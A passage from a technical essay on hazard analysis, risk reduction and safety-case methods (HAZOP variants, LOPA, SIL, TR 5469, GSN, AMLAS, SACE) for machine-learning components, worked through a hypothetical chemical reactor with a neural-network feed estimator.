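Stefanakos and colleagues defined the procedure for their mammography robot with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives, then used SHARD to find technical and procedural deviations and STPA to find unsafe actions by the people involved. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about the robot's state, rather than from broken components. Because they used the two methods for different purposes, the study doesn't show which would have missed more on its own. The robot was also a prototype, and they caution that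 SHARD's findings lose much of their value if the finished system differs from the design they analysed.

### Extending HAZOP into the training process

None of these methods automatically covers how developers made the model. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2022 workshop paper by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, addresses this with a method called HILLS, which divides a system into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each. The system level covers hardware, users and data transmission. The ML-lifecycle level covers building and deploying the model, including data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings. The inner-ML level covers groups of layers inside the trained network.

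Their case study is an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and an object detector to find a dock. They defined 11 nodes across the three levels. They gave the guidewords "part of", "less" and "more" new meanings, so that "less" could refer to too little data. They also added guidewords such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last of which refers to data that an attacker has altered.

At the system level, "no action" on the link from the camera could send the vehicle on an erratic path, and a proposed remedy was a separate acoustic guidance system. At the lifecycle level, a person could mislabel images ("wrong label"), leading to poor accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because it can't damage anything until it affects the hardware. The inner-ML rows are less convincing as hazard analysis. In one of them, the cause of wrong outputs is too few layers and the recommended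 fix is more layers, which is ordinary design advice not tied to a particular accident.

The lifecycle level would help with the reactor. An analyst applying "part of" to data collection would ask which catalysts the training batches covered. Applying it to data preparation would lead to the 18 batches that developers removed because of cooling faults. "Less" would point to the small amount of data from below 65 °C. The system description contains all three facts, so the analyst could answer these questions.

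HILLS is weaker at connecting its levels. It links them by matching guidewords, so "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if experts choose the same words, and two people could easily use different words for one cause. They also sketch a probability network that connects threats, causes and remedies, but its figures are illustrative. The study shows that a team can fill in the worksheets. It doesn't compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP, so it doesn't show how many hazards the extra levels would add.

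Molloy (2022) adapts guidewords for systems that perceive their surroundings and partially analyses a road vehicle. The method also considers environmental effects, which would matter more for a camera on an inspection robot than for the reactor's network.

### Chambers's factory vehicle

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts four established methods. Chambers is a scientist at HSE, but the presentation carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, and its worksheets are labelled "conceptual". The case study is a self-driving vehicle that uses cameras and laser ranging to carry materials around a factory.

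The HAZOP worksheet adds guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one row, the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and could hit someone. Some of the added guidewords are harder to use than the original guidewords. Operators can measure whether flow is higher than intended, but "bias amplification" is already a diagnosis, and a team would need to know something about the training data to apply it sensibly.

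The second worksheet is an FMEA with scores. Misinterpreting the surroundings gets 9 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, so its risk number is 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attack on the sensors gets 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. The attack has the highest severity of the four failures on the sheet but the lowest risk number, so a company that dealt with the failures in descending order of risk number would deal with it last.

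Chambers also uses a fault tree, which works backwards from a collision to its possible causes, and a worksheet for protection layers, with a column for whether each layer is independent. In the first scenario, Chambers notes that the vehicle's anomaly detector could share weaknesses with its main AI if both learned from similar data. The worksheet still gives the detector full credit in calculating how often collisions would occur. It also counts a remote override and an emergency stop button as separate layers, although both need a person, possibly the same one, to notice the danger in time.

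Chambers concludes that most of the AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms, and that nobody can assume protection layers are independent. The first conclusion partly reflects the study's scope, which excluded hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and software. A frozen thermocouple would therefore fall outside that scope, although H-4 illustrates the second conclusion well.

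### Pathologies and several views of one system

Adelard's approach calls unwanted AI behaviours, such as hallucination, confirmation bias and data drift, "pathologies" and distinguishes them from their symptoms. Each pathology has causes in the algorithm, data or software, and may have symptoms that people or monitors can observe. For the reactor, the pathology might be drift caused by an ageing catalyst, and the symptom a growing gap between estimates and laboratory measurements. This symptom will be hard to notice if the laboratory rarely measures unreacted feed. Some pathologies have no visible symptom, because a wrong answer can be plausible. The possible pathologies also depend on the type of model. For example, a classifier doesn't hallucinate, but it can be consistently biased because it relies on the wrong features.

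A team would consider these pathologies during the third of four phases. During scoping, it decides what the analysis includes and looks up known problems with similar systems. During modelling, it draws several views of the system, which might include the architecture, operator tasks, supply chain and control relationships. During hazard identification, it applies guidewords to data flows and looks for pathologies in each view. During acceptance and monitoring, it reviews the risks, checks how well it has covered the possible pathologies and decides what should trigger another analysis.

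For the reactor, the supply-chain view would lead people to consider that the catalyst manufacturer might change its process, and the task view would lead them to ask whether an operator has time to notice a frozen number. A single large diagram could cover both, but it would probably be harder to discuss.

This is a proposal, however, and it is incomplete. Adelard itself recommends further research to build a broad list of pathologies and matching guidewords. Until that list exists, a team that reports having covered every known pathology means only those on the list it used.

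### Which method finds more?

Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026) define scenario completeness as the extent to which a study has identified and documented all credible hazard scenarios. Completeness is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of those scenarios. Researchers can get around this by choosing a system with a flaw that they know about and the analysts don't.

Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most useful comparison of this kind. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system entered service, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP on it that generated 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, and the HAZOP had missed a contributing factor, the cut-off of a seal gas supply valve when another unit tripped. A separate team then applied STPA, using only design information from before start-up and without knowing about the fire. This team found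 the causes and the necessary corrections with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time.

The result is impressive, but the comparison's design favours STPA. The researchers used a plant where the HAZOP had already missed a flaw, so STPA could only match or beat HAZOP on that flaw. A fair test would also include accidents that an STPA team had failed to anticipate. Leveson, who devised STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. She also argues that many published comparisons are unfair to STPA because they compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

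The fertiliser study did not involve an ML component. HILLS, Chambers's worksheets and Adelard's phases all lack a comparable test, so claims that they find more hazards than ordinary methods rest on worked examples and plausible reasoning. A fairly simple experiment could test these claims. Researchers could hide several known problems in the description of a plant with a learned model, give it to independent teams using different methods, and count how many problems each method found. They could then remove the training record from some copies to measure how much the description contributes.

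### When nobody has specified correct behaviour

A more basic objection to analysing the reactor's network in this way is that it has no complete specification, only its training data, whereas *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes HAZOP as an investigation of "deviations from specified behaviour". Adelard concludes that developers often cannot identify every possible failure of an ML component, and considers a systematic analysis of the inputs that would cause failures "essentially impossible". If Adelard is right, a list of failures for the network will always be incomplete, whatever guidewords the team uses.

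The team can define hazards by what an output does to the plant. Adelard distinguishes the region where a system is known to work well from the region where it remains safe, and derives the safe region from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis of the whole system. The reactor's network produces a single number, and the team knows how the operator uses it. If the display reads 20 kilograms when the true amount is 35, the network has made an error, but the vessel is still far from its limit. If the display reads below 50 when the true amount is above 80, the alarm is silent during a dangerous build-up. The team can fully describe this second case without knowing which inputs would produce it.

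Miller and Lakhani recommend similar reasoning for severe accidents in conventional plants. They suggest assuming that the bad outcome happens, then asking what would detect it and limit the damage. In their example, a team that can't find a specific cause for severe compressor vibration can still recommend vibration sensors and gas detectors.

This is a good answer for the reactor, where one number has a limited and well-understood effect, but it is less satisfactory for a system with more authority. A robot that plans its own movements can do harm through a long sequence of individually harmless actions, and Adelard notes that an unusual but correct plan may be hard to distinguish from a failure. In both cases the team still doesn't know what causes the errors, so it knows which ones would be dangerous but not how often to expect them.

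Defining hazards by their effects also requires the team to know the plant. The 80-kilogram limit comes from the chemists' understanding of the reaction, and a change of catalyst could make both the limit and the network's estimate wrong. At Moerdijk, a team that worked backwards from every dangerous effect it could imagine might still have missed the reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst, because everyone believed the two could not react.

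## Safety requirements and how much risk reduction can be claimed

Hazard record H-1 lists what could make the network's estimate too low and which safeguards would still protect the reactor. To judge whether those safeguards are good enough, an engineer also needs to know how often dangerous underestimates happen, how often each safeguard fails, and how rare the accident has to be. Any shortfall becomes a safety requirement, with a testable number, on a part in the system description.

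Process companies usually do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analysts take one accident scenario at a time. They start with the yearly frequency *f* of the event that sets it off, then multiply by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it:

accidents a year = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ …

The layers must be independent of whatever starts the accident as well as of each other.

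Two international standards sort these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs) for safeguards built from sensors, logic and valves. IEC 61508 covers industry in general, and IEC 61511 is the version for process plants.

| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
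| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A value on the boundary between two levels belongs to the lower one, so a trip that fails once in 100 demands is SIL 1. These ranges apply to safeguards that face no more than one demand a year. The standards rate safeguards that face more frequent demands by their dangerous failures per hour.

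Besides the number, a level requires developers to follow set methods for specifying, designing and checking the safeguard, because software mistakes don't arise at random the way valve wear does. These methods are hard to apply to a trained network too, because nobody can trace its requirements into its parameters.

### The sum for the reactor

Suppose a dangerous underestimate is one where the display stays below the 50-kilogram alarm while the true amount of unreacted feed passes 80. With invented but plausible figures, the sum looks like this:

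| Step | Chance | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes a dangerous underestimate | 1 in 100, over 400 batches | 4 |
| The operator doesn't notice | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| The high-temperature trip fails | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |
| The relief system fails | 1 in 100 | 0.0002 |

The company's target is 0.00001 accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years, so the result is 20 times too high.

The trip's 1 in 100 figure holds only if stopping the feed at 90 °C is early enough, because the feed already in the vessel keeps reacting. The chemists would have to confirm that 90 °C is early enough. The trip's two demands a year are also just over the limit for the table of integrity levels, so an engineer would treat the calculation as a first estimate.

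A fixed network gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it doesn't fail at random the way a valve does. Adelard still considers it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, because nobody can say precisely which inputs cause them. The randomness comes from which batches the plant happens to run, so the network's failure rate of 1 in 100 depends on the mix of batches.

### Fifteen years of batches

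The company could try to close the gap by improving the network. It would have to make dangerous underestimates 20 times rarer, reducing them to 1 batch in 2,000, and demonstrate that it had done so.

If the chance of a dangerous underestimate is *p* in each batch, and the batches are independent, the chance of *n* batches in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the company needs a run so long that a network no better than the target would have at most a 5% chance of producing it. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

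*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1/2,000, *n* is 5,990 clean batches, which takes about 15 years at 400 batches a year. The existing claim of 1 in 100 needs only 299 clean batches, or about nine months. For small *p*, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

The long test is also easy to fail. If one dangerous underestimate occurs, the company needs about 9,500 batches in total to make the same claim, which takes nearly 24 years. A network that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of making at least one such error in the original run. It would need to be ten times better than the target to have roughly a three in four chance of passing. The test would still take as long, because its length depends on the claim, not the network's quality. Retraining restarts the count, so if the company retrained every year, each year's 400 batches would support a claim of only about 1 in 134, even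 if all were clean.

Adelard judged in March 2026 that AI components cannot yet match the reliability of conventional software, measured for instance as a probability of failure on demand. It considers the difficulties of specifying and testing them effectively insurmountable with current technology, except in the simplest applications. The reactor's network is fairly simple, with a handful of inputs and one output, and it can be checked against laboratory measurements. This makes a failure probability of 1 in 100 achievable, but not 1 in 2,000.

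The count also holds only within the operating domain in the system description, so it would support no figure for another catalyst. Even within that domain, it holds only for a similar mix of conditions. Suppose 5% of the 5,990 batches, about 300, ran mainly below 65 °C. Those batches support a claim of only 1 in 100 for cool running. If a new product made half of all batches cool, the same clean record would support an overall rate of about 1 in 200, even though no batch had left the domain.

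The same assumption appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes. The report treats statistical evidence as valid only when the test data resemble the data in use. It suggests including more examples of rare events with serious consequences, in proportion to their risk. The reactor's operators could run more cool batches during the test, then work out a separate rate for them.

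Simulation could supply thousands of batches in a day. TR 5469 accepts it as a source of evidence, provided that developers first check the simulator against the real system and show that it can reveal the faults they are looking for. The reactor simulator would therefore have to include loss of catalyst activity. If its programmers assumed fresh catalyst A, all 5,990 simulated batches would repeat the omission in the training data.

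### A feed interlock closes the gap

An independent interlock on the feed gains the missing factor of 20 much more cheaply, because it can fail as often as 1 time in 20:

0.0002 × 1/20 = 0.00001

The interlock could have its own flow meter and coolant instruments, and compare the feed added with the heat released. If too little heat has been released, unreacted feed must be building up, so the interlock closes its own valve. This comparison is too crude for setting the feed rate, but it doesn't depend on the training data. It would also detect a build-up caused by an ageing catalyst, because each kilogram of feed gives off the same heat when it eventually reacts.

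Engineers can support a figure of 1 in 20 with ordinary maintenance records. If the interlock develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average, and a technician tests it every two years, a fault goes undiscovered for about a year on average. The interlock is therefore out of action about a twentieth of the time. The company would have to build the interlock as a separate safety system at SIL 1, rather than add it to the plant's control software, because IEC 61511 limits the credit for a safeguard in the ordinary control system to a factor of 10.

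If the company used a second neural network instead, it would have to catch 19 of every 20 dangerous underestimates by the first, which is much harder than being right in 19 batches out of 20. The first network's errors will tend to occur in unusual batches, where a second network trained on the same 1,200 batches is also weak. Adelard notes that changing the order of the training data or using different subsets may add some diversity, but with unpredictable effects, and that incorrect training data may call for greater diversity. TR 5469 lists several ways to make redundant models differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Even with all of those, the company would need evidence that the two networks rarely fail together.

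The shared thermocouple, T-101, breaks the multiplication altogether. Suppose that once in 20 years, the dangerous underestimate happens because T-101 has frozen. The trip then receives the same frozen reading, so its chance of failure is 1, not 1 in 100:

0.05 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/100 = 0.00025

This one rare cause produces more accidents than the original sum gave for all causes, an error that checking the arithmetic could not have revealed. The corrected total is about 0.00045 a year. The new interlock reduces it to about 0.000022, still more than twice the target. The total returns to 0.00001 only when the trip also has its own temperature sensor.

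The company can now write its requirements, each tied to a hazard record and a described part:

| Requirement | Hazard records | Part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-1: within its operating domain, the network makes a dangerous underestimate in no more than 1 batch in 100 | H-1 | Model 2.3 | 299 batches in a row without one, confirmed by laboratory measurements |
| SR-2: the feed interlock fails no more than 1 time in 20 and shares no sensor or valve with the network or the trip | H-1, H-2, H-3 | Feed interlock | Failure records; a test every two years |
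| SR-3: the trip has its own temperature sensor and fails no more than 1 time in 100 | H-4 | High-temperature trip | Wiring check; regular tests |
| SR-4: the operator notices at least half of dangerous underestimates | H-1 | Operator tasks | Trials on a training simulator |

The interlock and the new sensor did not exist when the team wrote the system description. The company has to add them, then analyse how they could fail or cause new problems.

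### Setting limits for a monitor

In Adelard's scheme, a monitor such as the interlock should act when the plant is about to leave either the safe region, which is derived from the hazard analysis, or the effective region, where the supplier's specification and tests show that the AI works well.

For the reactor, the safe region ends at 80 kilograms of unreacted feed. The effective region covers the temperatures, feed rates and catalyst used in the tests. Software can easily check temperature and feed rate, but those checks concern the effective region, not the safe region. Before the company added the interlock, monitors could detect the plant leaving the safe region only from the network's own estimate.

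The limit has to allow for delay. At a feed rate of 8 kilograms a minute, an interlock that takes 90 seconds to detect the problem and close its valve lets in another 12 kilograms. To keep the total from exceeding 80 kilograms, it has to start acting at 68 kilograms or below. Wiggins and Hume call this a handover hazard in their slides on hazard analysis and assurance, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLEGENCE AND FUNCTIONAL SAFETY*. They recommend asking how fast control can pass from the AI to the safety system, how often that might happen, and whether the AI could overwhelm the safety system with demands.

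A very low limit can remove the reason for having an AI component. TR 5469 warns that tight limits can make the component behave just like its limiter. If the interlock acted at 30 kilograms, it would constantly interrupt good batches, and the operator would learn to feed at whatever rate avoided triggering it.

British safety law also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adelard observes that if limits keep a system safe whatever the AI does, the system would be equally safe with a random number generator in the AI's place. The company must therefore also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. This may be difficult for the reactor, because its fallback, slow feeding on a fixed schedule, doesn't use the network's estimate and so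 can't be affected by a bad one. The network's main benefit is shorter batches, and the company will have to explain why they are worth the added risk.

The company can't skip the 15 years of testing by taking a model's confidence score of 99.95% and entering 1 in 2,000 in the sum. Adelard rules this out because little evidence links such scores to the probability of a correct answer. TR 5469 considers the scores useful after careful calibration, but it also notes that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Calibration wouldn't save much time, because the company would need about as many batches as before to show that "99.95%" really means 1 error in 2,000.

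### Does the operator count as a protection layer?

SR-4 has the least demanding target in the table, and probably the hardest to defend. Analysts often credit an operator's response to an alarm with 1 failure in 10 if the alarm works independently of whatever went wrong and leaves enough time to act. The reactor's alarm, which relies on the faulty estimate, meets neither condition.

Adelard accepts human supervision only where the person can recognise that something is wrong and bring the system to a safe state. It quotes a joint paper by the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators, which warns that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, so that "the human is no longer an effective backup".

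Experiments support the warning. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some had an automated aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Trained operators might do better than students. But the students had working gauges, and the reactor's operator has no gauge for unreacted feed, so a figure of one half may be generous.

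A human check can even add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know the road is icy, can't see why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. Similarly, if the network correctly reports a build-up in a cool reactor vessel, an experienced operator might find the number implausible and keep feeding.

The company could strengthen the check by giving the operator independent information, such as a laboratory sample halfway through each batch. It could also measure SR-4 by showing operators falsely low estimates on a training simulator, preferably after weeks of correct ones, and counting how many they question. Adelard thinks operators need to be able to do the task without the AI in order to judge its output, and warns that relying on the AI could erode that ability.

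The company could instead claim no risk reduction from the operator. This would only double the estimated accident rate, and an interlock that fails 1 time in 40 instead of 1 in 20 would offset that. That improvement is likely to be easier than proving how alert people will be at four in the morning.

### What the standards allow

Conventional functional safety standards offer little help with the network itself. TR 5469 notes that some of them explicitly forbid AI. The IET acknowledges a gap between AI techniques and those the standards recommend, and expects developers to fill it with alternative safety arguments. Where no accepted practice exists, its guidance allows them to argue from first principles, but recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. The IET also considers it critical to use a system only in the conditions it was validated for.

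TR 5469 is more specific. It classifies an application first by how the AI relates to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network that trips the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the trip |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, B2 if not | A model that helps to design the interlock |
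| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The network that estimates unreacted feed |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that schedules deliveries |

The network fits level C because its errors change how often the plant needs the trip, which is the report's example of an indirect effect.

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for class I, while class II needs additional methods that developers can identify. For class III, no adequate methods were known when TR 5469 came out in 2024. Deep learning models usually fall into class II or III. The reactor's developers could make a reasonable case for class II, because the network has one output with a well-understood effect and they can check that output against measurements. If an assessor put the network in class III, TR 5469 would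 offer no way to use it at any level except D.

Level D is also the only one at which TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning in use. Wiggins and Hume caution that online learning can change how often a plant calls on its safety system, so the assumptions in the risk assessment hold only for a limited time. If the reactor's network drifted from 4 dangerous underestimates a year to 8, the expected number of accidents would double even with no change to the trip, the interlock or the relief system.

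TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The first contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The second contains guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third contains examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of it on 11 April 2026.

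The IEC has also prepared a third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the 2010 edition and clarify how the standard's scope applies to AI. The part containing the definitions reached the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026, according to the IEC project record. Draft wording published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard as it stands to class I algorithms, but applies it to class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. A company that wanted the network itself to trip the feed would therefore have to show that the network belongs in class II and then meet both documents.

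## How the safety argument refers to the description and the hazards

The safety argument explains why meeting requirements SR-1 to SR-4 would make the reactor acceptably safe. It starts from a claim about the whole system and supports it with smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test result or an inspection to support directly. The argument refers to the system description to identify the plant, and to the hazard records to identify the dangers it covers.

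Engineers can write the safety argument as prose, but many draw it as a diagram, which makes unsupported claims easier to spot.

### Two notations

The two common notations are the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main elements:

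| Element | Shape | Content | Example from the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The network makes a dangerous underestimate in no more than 1 batch in 100 |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Consider each safeguard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The log of 299 clean batches |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Background that limits or defines a claim | System description, issue 3 |
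| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the argument deliberately leaves unsupported | The laboratory measures unreacted feed to within 2 kilograms |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a claim or strategy is reasonable | The company's risk policy sets the accident target |

Arrows with solid heads connect a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to context, assumptions and justifications. No claim may support itself, even indirectly. Context and assumptions apply to their claim and everything beneath it, while a justification applies only to its own element. If the top claim has "catalyst A" as context, every claim below it holds only for catalyst A. This avoids repetition, but a reader who sees "1 batch in 100" three pages later may not realise that the figure depends on the catalyst.

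The context element has a more serious ambiguity. Suppose an engineer attaches "system description, issue 3" to the top claim. One reader may think issue 3 only defines "the reactor", while another may assume somebody has checked that it is accurate. Graydon warns in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that definitions of the element allow several interpretations, which can lead to misplaced confidence. The safest solution is to make the accuracy of the description a separate claim with its own evidence.

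Assumptions also need an owner. Adelard notes that an assumption can mark a question that another party has to settle. For example, if the reactor's developers assume that technicians calibrate the flow meter every month, someone at the plant has to confirm this.

CAE uses a similar tree of claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain it in a set of argument templates that Adelard produced for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. An argument in CAE is the reasoning that connects a claim to its support, and they limit it to five kinds of step:

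- splitting a claim into parts
- replacing it with an equivalent claim about something else
- making it more precise
- calculating or proving it
- supporting it directly with evidence

Each step in the argument can have a side claim, which explains why the support is sufficient. The side claim for the calculation of the reactor's accident rate would be that the safeguards fail independently. This was false while the trip and the network shared thermocouple T-101.

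Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE example that attaches evidence to a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. A reader can't tell from such a diagram why the evidence is enough.

A GSN argument could record the independence of the safeguards as an assumption or as another goal. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, UK Ministry of Defence guidance on ASEMS Online, describes the two techniques as similar. For the reactor, writing down the independence claim would matter more than the choice of notation. SCSC points out that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

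### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method that provides GSN argument templates and a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages run alongside the development of the ML component, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Argues that |
|---|---|---|---|
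| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements; system and environment descriptions | Requirements that developers can test a model against; results of an expert review or simulation | The new requirements preserve the intent of the originals |
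| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | Development and internal test data | A model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The type of model, its parameters and the way developers built it suit the requirements |
| 5. Verification | The model; verification data | Test results and sometimes mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use |
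| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; details of the hardware | A log of assumptions; results of tests on the installed system | The component still meets its requirements once installed, and someone will deal with any assumption that fails |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. At stage 1, the detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it. At stage 2, this requirement becomes a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors. The developers then have to show that a model with that score meets the original requirement.

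The reactor's developers would face the same problem with SR-1. They might normally measure a model like theirs by its average error, but that would be a poor translation of the requirement. Suppose the estimate is 40 kilograms too low for ten minutes in 1 batch out of 20, and off by 1 kilogram the rest of the time. With five hours of feeding in each batch, the average error is still less than 1.1 kilograms, but the network could be making dangerous underestimates five times as often as SR-1 allows.

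A better requirement would be that, in at least 99 batches out of 100, the estimate is no more than 20 kilograms too low whenever the true amount is above 50 kilograms. The alarm would then sound by the time the vessel holds 70 kilograms, leaving the operator about 75 seconds before it reaches 80, at a feed rate of 8 kilograms a minute. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which state the variations in conditions that the model must handle. For the road-sign detector these include rain, fog and glare, and for the reactor they might include coolant temperature and catalyst age.

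At stage 3, the developers of the road-sign detector remove German signs from data intended for British roads, and add synthetic images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain. For the reactor, balance would probably be the hardest requirement to meet. Because operators try to keep unreacted feed low, few batches have come near 80 kilograms, so the network has had the least training where its errors are most dangerous. Developers check completeness against the features that the description identifies as important, so data that didn't cover the catalyst's activity would still pass if nobody had mentioned it.

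The verification data at stage 5 deliberately include many difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. These cases are good for finding failures but not for estimating how often they happen, so the company would need a set of difficult batches as well as the 299 ordinary ones that support SR-1.

Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests. Existing tools can sometimes prove that a small change in the inputs won't change the output much, although Paterson and colleagues say they can't yet handle many of the large networks used in industry. The reactor's network has only a few inputs, so it might be possible to prove that a 1 °C error in T-101 never changes the estimate by more than 3 kilograms. But such a proof wouldn't cover the frozen reading in H-4, which was 13 °C too high.

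Stage 6 deals with differences between the developers' computers and the real installation. For example, a smaller version of a model that fits on the car's hardware may be less accurate, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that hardware. For the reactor, one assumption would be that the plant database supplies current values, which stops being true in H-2. Monitoring continues after installation to check whether the component still meets its requirements and whether changes in the organisation or surroundings could make the requirements themselves wrong.

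### The requirements AMLAS starts from

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes system safety requirements as an input at stage 1 and does not generate them. Its argument contains an explicit assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements. The evidence for this assumption is left to the safety case for the whole system.

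This is a reasonable division of work, because a team that trains neural networks may know little about relief valves. But the component's argument can then be flawless even when the plant is dangerous. The same complete AMLAS argument for SR-1 could have been made before the company added the feed interlock and gave the trip its own sensor, when the estimated accident rate was 45 times the target.

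A careful team might still have noticed the shared sensor. Under the 2021 guidance, the system description should show how the component relates to sensors and other parts, and teams should consider redundancy when they set the component's requirements. Anyone who traced the temperature signal to do this would have reached the trip. But if the description omitted the connection, the hazard analysis and the requirements would omit it too, and a team following AMLAS would then produce good evidence for incomplete requirements.

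Published applications suggest that this early work is often the hardest part. Paterson and colleagues describe how Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was difficult because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment and how a recommendation could contribute to it. Borg and colleagues reported similar results for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Hawkins and colleagues completed all the stages for a wildfire alert system and based their argument on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

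In an application to prostate cancer diagnosis, the team discovered after the system was in use that it could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They had not included this hazard in the hazard analysis during design, so they had to go back to stage 1. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have counted this dangerous result as a success.

These cases show that teams can follow AMLAS and produce an argument, and that the process can prompt useful discussions. They don't show whether AMLAS finds more problems than other methods, and none of them involves a process plant. Paterson and colleagues claim to have only some evidence that the method is applicable, mostly for supervised learning.

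### SACE and the wider system

York researchers designed a second method, SACE, to cover the system-level work that comes before AMLAS. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. The team first defines what the system can do on its own, the conditions in which it will operate and the situations it may meet there. It then looks for hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. From these it derives rules for safe operation, and then safety requirements for each level of the design. Later stages cover failures that the design introduces, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. Where a part uses machine learning, the team applies AMLAS.

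SACE also requires evidence for the description. A small black square on its diagrams, called an assurance claim point, marks each item that needs a separate argument for trusting it. The operating context, the list of hazardous scenarios and the safety requirements all have one. This would remove the ambiguity that Graydon found in GSN's context element, at least for the most important documents.

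The level of detail can be hard to choose. One of the guide's examples describes an office with "walls" and "doors" but doesn't give their material, although some of a delivery robot's sensors can't detect translucent walls or doors. The entry "Catalyst A" has a similar gap if it omits how long the drum has been in storage. But adding every such detail produces too many combinations to analyse.

SACE can still leave gaps because, as Hawkins and colleagues accept, nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment such as a city street. The method also relies on an existing safety process and covers only activities before the system enters service. It is designed for systems that make decisions without direct human control, so it fits the reactor's advisory network poorly. The reactor company would probably take its requirements from its HAZOP and layer of protection analysis, but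 it could borrow the assurance claim points.

### Adelard's templates and defeaters

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues make the safety argument justify the hazard analysis instead of assuming that it is right. They require claims that the risk criteria are adequate, the method is appropriate and the analysts are competent. They also require claims that the results include all relevant scenarios, credible causes and possible controls. Other templates cover requirements, monitors, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. The examples are a military transport vehicle and a surveillance drone.

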